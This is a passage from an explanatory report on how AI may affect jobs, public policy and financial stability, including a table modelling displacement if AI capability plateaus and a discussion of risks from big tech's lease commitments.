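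A tax on layoffs could reduce the harm that firms do to each other. In the earlier example of ten firms that sell to one another's workers, replacing a worker saved a firm $20 a day but cost the other nine $31.50 in lost sales. With a tax of $31.50, the firm would keep the worker. If AI cost $30 a day instead of $80, the firm would pay the tax and automate anyway, and the industry as a whole would be better off. But no tax office knows these numbers, and firms could avoid the tax by never hiring the worker.

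Slowing AI would give people time to adjust, because the same number of job losses causes far less unemployment when spread over 20 years instead of four. But it would also delay the benefits. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, AI adds 8.3% to GDP by 2030, worth about $2.7 trillion a year at today's prices. A country that slowed down alone would also lose some business to countries that didn't.

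### What economists and the public want

Karger and colleagues asked the people in their forecasting survey whether the United States should adopt six specific policies:

| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, with up to $25,000 a year for two years | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| Unemployment benefits of 75% of salary for 18 months | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| Spending 0.4% of GDP a year on speeding up AI | 55.8% | 44.6% |
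| Basic income of $1,000 a month | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| Tax on heavy AI electricity use | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 57.1% |

The public backed both narrow and broad measures, while economists mostly preferred the narrow ones. The two groups disagreed most about the job guarantee, even though economists expected it to raise participation more than any of the other policies. Some of the economists' doubts may be about funding, since the survey's version relied on a 0.5% sales tax, which would raise enough for only 2 or 3 million jobs.

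The survey's policy questions did not specify how fast AI would improve, and most economists thought rapid progress unlikely. Their support for retraining is therefore weak evidence of what they would want if AI could do most jobs. Several wrote that labour market programmes might not keep up in that case.

Some economists want governments to act before the evidence is clear. On 13 July 2026, Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab published "We Must Act Now", a statement warning of a transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). The four-sentence statement calls for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" but names no taxes or benefits. That probably helped it attract so many signatures,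 since people who disagree about basic income can all sign it.

### Proposals from AI companies

Executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed, and some AI companies have made their own proposals. In 2025 Anthropic published a list of policies ranging from training grants if AI's effects were mild to national wealth funds if they were severe. Amodei has said the answer will involve taxes on people like him and perhaps on AI companies in particular. OpenAI suggested this year that governments rely more on taxing capital, by raising taxes on large capital gains, company profits or the returns from AI.

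These companies have an interest in the answer, because a promise of compensation makes it easier to argue against slowing AI down, much as Trade Adjustment Assistance made it easier to lower tariffs. A tax on profits also costs a company nothing while it is losing money, and a general tax on capital gains would fall on all rich investors, not only those who own AI companies. Anthropic also published the paper with the 9% figure, although the paper's worst case, in which compensation takes 84% of the gains, is unfavorable to the industry. The proposals may still be good, but a company's support for a future tax is weaker evidence of its commitment than its support for a bill that Congress is about to vote on.

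### What had become law by December 2026

In May 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order that The Decoder's *California governor signs first US executive order to protect workers* describes as the first of its kind by a US governor. It tells state agencies to study subsidies for firms that keep their workers and "universal basic capital", which would give every citizen a stake in shares or funds, but it doesn't pay for either. Mondaq's *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order Requiring New Oversight* (2026) lists the deadlines, including 90 days for a public dashboard of AI's effects on employment and 180 days for a review of severance pay and other support.

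On 30 September Newsom signed four laws about AI at work, summarised in Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). One stops employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss people, and requires a person to check the decision. Two restrict surveillance, such as AI that infers workers' emotions. The fourth makes employers disclose when AI or other automation is a substantial cause of a mass layoff. Unions sponsored the laws on dismissal and layoffs, and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed both because of the cost and the possible penalties. None of the four gives displaced workers money or training.

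The federal government has one small programme that resembles the wealth funds, though Congress didn't design it for AI. Under the 2025 tax law, each American child born from 2025 to 2028 gets $1,000 in an account invested in shares. If the shares return 5% a year after inflation, the $1,000 would be worth about $2,400 by the child's 18th birthday.

California's disclosure law may prove the most useful of these measures, because governments need to know where AI is displacing people before they can help. From 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures* (2026), a layoff notice must say how many layoffs are due to AI, which tasks it will take over and what kind of system will do them. The state will publish a summary every quarter. But the rules apply only to workplaces that have had at least 75 staff in the past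 year, and generally only to layoffs of 50 or more people. An employer that uses AI instead of replacing people who leave won't have to report it.

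## What adjustment looks like if progress plateaus

These policies would be easier to design if AI stopped improving, because lawmakers would know what kind of AI they were planning for. The benefit to workers would depend on what AI could do by then.

### Three kinds of plateau

If AI capability stopped near today's level, agents would write most of the code at AI companies and finish many day-long software tasks. But they would keep failing at most of Epoch AI's own office work, and an insurer would still want a clerk to look at photographs of damaged cars. A displaced bookkeeper could move to plenty of jobs that AI can't do, though many would pay less.

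AI capability might instead level off in the mid-2030s, after surpassing humans at most skills. Knowing its abilities would help workers little if AI could already do most of the jobs they might retrain for. If robots had caught up too, pay could keep falling for years after the last improvement, towards the cost of running a machine.

AI could also keep improving at tasks a computer can check while it stalls on judgment and physical work. In the Government Office for Science's Slow Burn scenario, which comes close to this, AI outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity by 2030 and writes nearly all code, but skilled people are still better at setting goals, negotiating and making sensitive decisions. Robots do only repetitive jobs in places like factories. Many office workers spend their days managing several agents, and displaced workers often take large pay cuts when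 they change career.

Benchmark scores would keep rising under this third kind of plateau, so someone who followed only benchmarks might not notice it. Journals and software teams would get little relief from their backlogs.

### Work left to absorb

"A plateau in capability does not mean a plateau in impact", according to *Preparing for the Age of AI*, appliedAI Institute's guide for European decision-makers. Firms would keep installing the AI that already exists. In *Modelling AI's macroeconomic impact*, Santaniello and Moroz (2026) expect adoption to follow an S-curve, speeding up towards the end of this decade and reaching 80% of possible uses in most rich countries by 2040.

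Suppose AI stops improving at the end of 2026, and is by then good enough to displace 10% of workers eventually, which is close to Goldman Sachs' latest estimate. Employers have made a tenth of the possible changes so far, and they make the rest along an S-curve that reaches 80% in 2040. If each displaced worker needs nine months to find another job, the flow looks like this:

| Year | Changes made so far | Workers displaced that year | Extra unemployment (points) |
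|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 13% | 0.26% | 0.2 |
| 2030 | 24% | 0.43% | 0.3 |
| 2035 | 53% | 0.64% | 0.5 |
| 2040 | 80% | 0.44% | 0.3 |
| 2046 | 95% | 0.14% | 0.1 |

Displacement keeps growing for about eight years after AI stops improving, then starts to shrink. At the peak, about 1.1 million Americans a year lose their jobs to AI, which adds about 6% to the number who become unemployed in an ordinary year. The first year looks almost the same as in the earlier example, where displacement doubled annually, but by the fourth year displacement in that example is about six times larger.

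After a plateau, fewer workers are displaced each year because the number of jobs AI can take stops growing. If AI kept improving until it could displace 30% of workers on the same timetable, the increase in unemployment would peak at about 1.4 percentage points. If progress stopped in 2035 with AI able to displace half of all workers, the increase would peak in the early 2040s at about 2.4 points, and probably higher, because finding work would take longer with so few jobs out of AI's reach.

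If progress plateaued early, schools and lawmakers could catch up. A college that started a two-year course in hospital billing could be fairly confident that the job would still exist when its students finished. When the EU's rules on AI in hiring took effect, they would still fit the software employers were using. The appliedAI Institute expects unemployment claims under a plateau to be "elevated but manageable", with only modest changes in tax revenue, but it describes a possible fiscal crisis if progress speeds up. These judgments cover only three years, so they don't include the peak in the table.

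### More than $3 trillion of commitments

An early plateau could also cause a financial crisis, because technology companies are spending as if demand for AI will keep growing very fast. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count described in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion is for leases that haven't started, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders, such as equipment and energy. Alphabet's total is over $1 trillion, nearly eight times what it was a year ago. The companies report these figures in different ways, and some of the spending is unrelated to data centres.

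The spending has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, so they spend more on running and expanding their businesses than they take in. OpenAI is in a weaker position. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) puts OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter at $10.9 billion, which means it spent about $2.10 for every dollar it earned.

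Much of what the companies have committed to pay in leases doesn't yet appear on their balance sheets. Under accounting rules, a company generally records a lease as a liability only once it can use the building. CNA's *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* reported in August that Oracle had $260 billion of leases that hadn't begun, nearly seven times the lease liabilities it had recorded. These leases generally run for 15 to 19 years, so Oracle will owe roughly $15 billion a year once they have all started. Oracle has warned that its leases may outlast its customers' contracts.

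A plateau near today's level could leave Oracle and the others with too few customers. If bigger models stopped being better, AI developers would have much less reason to rent computers for training and experiments. Rivals would catch up with the best models, and prices would fall. But firms would still be adopting AI, and in the example above they have 90% of the changes left to make. Oracle and the others would be fine if that demand grew quickly enough to cover leases signed in 2026.

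A crash could also happen for other reasons. In the Government Office for Science's Open Frontier scenario, AI share prices collapse in 2028 because businesses switch to cheaper models that anyone can download. AI remains useful, but the companies that spent most on developing it can't charge enough for it.

### From share prices to jobs

The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* explains how disappointment with AI would spread, starting with a fall in share prices. Investors who had borrowed to buy AI shares would then have to sell them to repay their loans, which would push prices down further. AI companies now make up half of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up from a quarter in 2022, according to Forbes BiH's *Centralna banka* (2026). A fall would therefore affect ordinary pension savers as well as people who chose to invest in AI.

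Lenders would suffer next. The Tribune's *Bank of England says AI investment boom raises financial risks* reports that by early September, borrowers had issued about $450 billion of AI-related debt this year, more than double the total for 2025. Analysts at JP Morgan think debt could pay for up to $4.1 trillion of AI investment between 2026 and 2030. Some of the financing is circular. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer that spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker's sales rise by $10 billion. If the developer then runs out of money, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer.

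Governments could also have to pay more to borrow if progress plateaus, because investors now expect AI to raise growth and make public debts easier to repay. The Bank of England estimated that a sharp fall in AI shares could cut UK GDP by as much as 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026). Forbes BiH reports that about half of that damage would come through bond markets and 36% through shares. A British builder who owns no shares could therefore lose work after a crash in American AI shares, because his customers' mortgages had become more expensive.

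*IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026) reports a similar global scenario from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), in which a sharp fall in AI investment could cut global GDP by 1.1% and US output by 1.8% by 2028. By a common rule of thumb, unemployment rises by about half a point for each 1% of lost output, so the US loss would put roughly 1.5 million Americans out of work. That is nearly twice the peak in the displacement table, so under an early plateau the crash might eliminate more jobs in a single year than AI itself.

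The two could also coincide. Goldman's Joseph Briggs expects firms to do much of their automating in recessions. If a recession in 2028 led employers to make three years' worth of the changes in the table at once, displacement would add about 0.8 percentage points to US unemployment on top of the 0.9 points from lost output, raising it from 4% to nearly 6%. A crash would also leave behind a lot of cheap computing power, which might make AI affordable for firms that had found it too expensive.

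The dot-com crash had similar effects. Telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than anyone needed, and several went bankrupt when the money ran out. US unemployment rose from about 4% in 2000 to just over 6% in 2003. The cables later carried cheap internet traffic. Data centres' buildings and power connections would also remain useful, but their chips would be out of date within a few years.

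So far, markets have absorbed several smaller shocks. AI shares fell sharply in July amid fears that development might slow, and The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns* reports that forced selling made the fall worse but didn't spread to core markets. On 13 October, South Korea's main share index closed 5.5% lower after another sell-off, according to Republic World's *IMF Raises Its Forecast for World Growth This Year* (2026). The IMF thinks even its correction scenario probably wouldn't cause a global recession.

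Governments and central banks may have less room to respond than usual, though. Central banks normally cut interest rates when spending collapses, but war in the Middle East has pushed up energy prices. The Bank of England raised rates this autumn for the first time in more than three years and expects inflation of nearly 5% in 2027, according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank also warns in its November report that high public debts limit how much governments can spend in a crisis.

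### Oxford Economics' four pathways

A crash would be over within a few years, but disappointment could lower incomes for decades. Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of AI* compares a central case with three alternatives. By 2060, GDP in the G7 group of large rich economies is 8% higher than in the central case under Breakthrough, the best case, and 4% lower under Disappointment.

| Pathway | Adoption and jobs | World growth per year in the 2030s |
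|---|---|---|
| Central case | Steady adoption, and workers adjust | 2.4% |
| Breakthrough | Fast adoption, and workers move easily | Nearly 3% |
| Disruption | Fast adoption, and displaced workers struggle to find new roles | 2.8% |
| Disappointment | Slow adoption that stops at a lower level | 2.2% |

Over ten years, these growth rates would make the world economy about 6% larger than in the central case under Breakthrough, and about 2% smaller under Disappointment. Breakthrough and Disruption have similar productivity gains, but growth is lower in Disruption because people without jobs buy less. The same effect drives Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's layoff trap.

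In the central case, AI makes the US economy 3.5% more productive over the next decade and 4.5% more productive in the long run, so a 4% loss from disappointing progress would cancel most of the gain. Firms that had invested heavily in AI would earn less than they expected and cut other investment, and falling share prices would make households poorer.

The range from 8% higher to 4% lower is narrow compared with Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, in which AI adds 32% to US GDP by 2030. Santaniello and Moroz model AI as a technology that can do a certain share of today's tasks, and growth returns to its usual rate once most firms have adopted it. All four pathways are therefore closer to versions of a plateau than to continued exponential progress. They are a reasonable guide to what would follow if AI stopped improving soon, but probably of little use if it kept improving.

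### A bright winter or mayhem

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes an early plateau in more detail. It contains the full version of the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario, in which investors lose patience once progress stalls and the ending depends on whether the leading company's last, enormous training run works.

In the first ending, "A Bright Winter", the run disappoints. AI shares collapse and many start-ups close. But tens of millions of people keep using coding assistants and research tools, cheap models run on phones, and doctors learn when to check AI's diagnoses. By 2029, most people see AI as just another tool. The crash hurts investors much more than workers, who have had time to adapt.

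In the second ending, "Decentralised Mayhem", the run succeeds. A rival releases a similar model that anyone can download, and by December 2027 a group of researchers has removed its safeguards. Hackers use the altered versions to attack shops, delivery companies and town councils. Nobody can recall a model once copies are online. Small firms end up paying AI companies for protection.

Özcan and colleagues were right that coding agents would be routine in software teams by mid-2026, but their scenario wrongly has an investment drought in late 2026, when technology companies were spending more than ever. Its lesson about security is more useful because it doesn't depend on the dates. Smaller organisations would still be defending themselves against today's AI years after a plateau began, and they would have the most trouble paying for that defence.

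### Students and employers who planned for faster AI

Some people are already making decisions that would look like mistakes if AI stopped improving. Undergraduate enrolment in US computing courses fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026 and by 18% over two years, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Graduate enrolment fell by 27% over the same two years. Most undergraduates who started this autumn will graduate in 2030.

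After the dot-com crash, the number of students newly choosing computer science at North American research universities roughly halved between 2000 and 2007, according to the Computing Research Association. Demand for programmers recovered, and employers spent years complaining of shortages. If AI stopped improving near today's level, firms would still need people who could work out why an agent's code had failed, and there might similarly be too few of them in the early 2030s.

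The students may still be right to avoid computing. If AI keeps improving at coding but stalls elsewhere, as in the third kind of plateau, someone who chose nursing over computing in 2026 will have chosen well. The drop in computing enrolment is fairly small, and total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so most of the students who avoided computing are probably studying something else.

Employers who have stopped hiring juniors are taking a bigger risk. An accountancy firm that hired none between 2025 and 2030 would have nobody with five to ten years' experience in 2035. It could recruit from other firms, but if they had all done the same, every firm would be competing for very few people. The accountants who did get a first job would benefit from the shortage.

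Graduates who weren't hired because employers expected AI to keep improving would have been harmed by a wrong forecast. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found in 2012 that Canadians who graduated into a typical recession earned about 9% less at first, and that the gap took around ten years to close. Even if employers started hiring again soon after a plateau, they might prefer that year's graduates to people who had spent four years doing something else.

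Governments can reduce this risk by choosing measures that would be useful either way. The appliedAI Institute lists 33 measures and considers five of them worth doing only if progress accelerates, including emergency retraining and emergency sources of tax revenue. It puts normal-scale retraining among the measures that make sense in any scenario, because displacement continues even if AI doesn't improve.

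### How likely a plateau is

On 6 August 2026, the appliedAI Institute estimated a 5% chance that AI progress would plateau over the next 36 months, a 50% chance that it would continue at its recent pace and a 45% chance that it would accelerate. This would be an early plateau, with AI in 2029 only marginally better than the best models of 2026. The figures are the institute's own judgment, and few other organisations have published probabilities. The Government Office for Science deliberately gave none for its scenarios.

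The forecasts collected by Karger and colleagues are a poor guide to a plateau, because even their slow scenario includes real improvements by 2030. The median respondent in each of the five groups, from economists to the general public, expected substantial advances by then.

Predictions of a plateau have a bad record so far. The psychologist Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. In November 2024, press reports said that OpenAI's next large model improved on its predecessor by less than the previous model had, but reasoning models then sped progress up. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, many commentators thought it showed that AI was levelling off. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon about five times as long as GPT-5's.

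Most of these predictions relied on a real limit, such as the supply of text, and failed because companies found another way to improve their models. One disappointing model or scarce input is therefore weak evidence of a plateau, but progress could still stop. Funding for AI research collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, after earlier methods failed to deliver what researchers had promised. Passenger jets got much faster until about 1960, but today's fly at roughly the same speed as the first successful ones.

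Even if a plateau is unlikely to start in the next three years, the chance of one starting within twenty could be fairly high. If the chance were 5% in every three-year period, it would be about 29% by 2046. The risk probably isn't constant, because spending on AI can't keep growing by 80% a year much beyond 2030. Unless AI has taken over most AI research by then, the early 2030s look like the most likely time for progress to level off. By then, AI would be able to do much more than it can now, and AI companies would have several more years of data centres to pay for.
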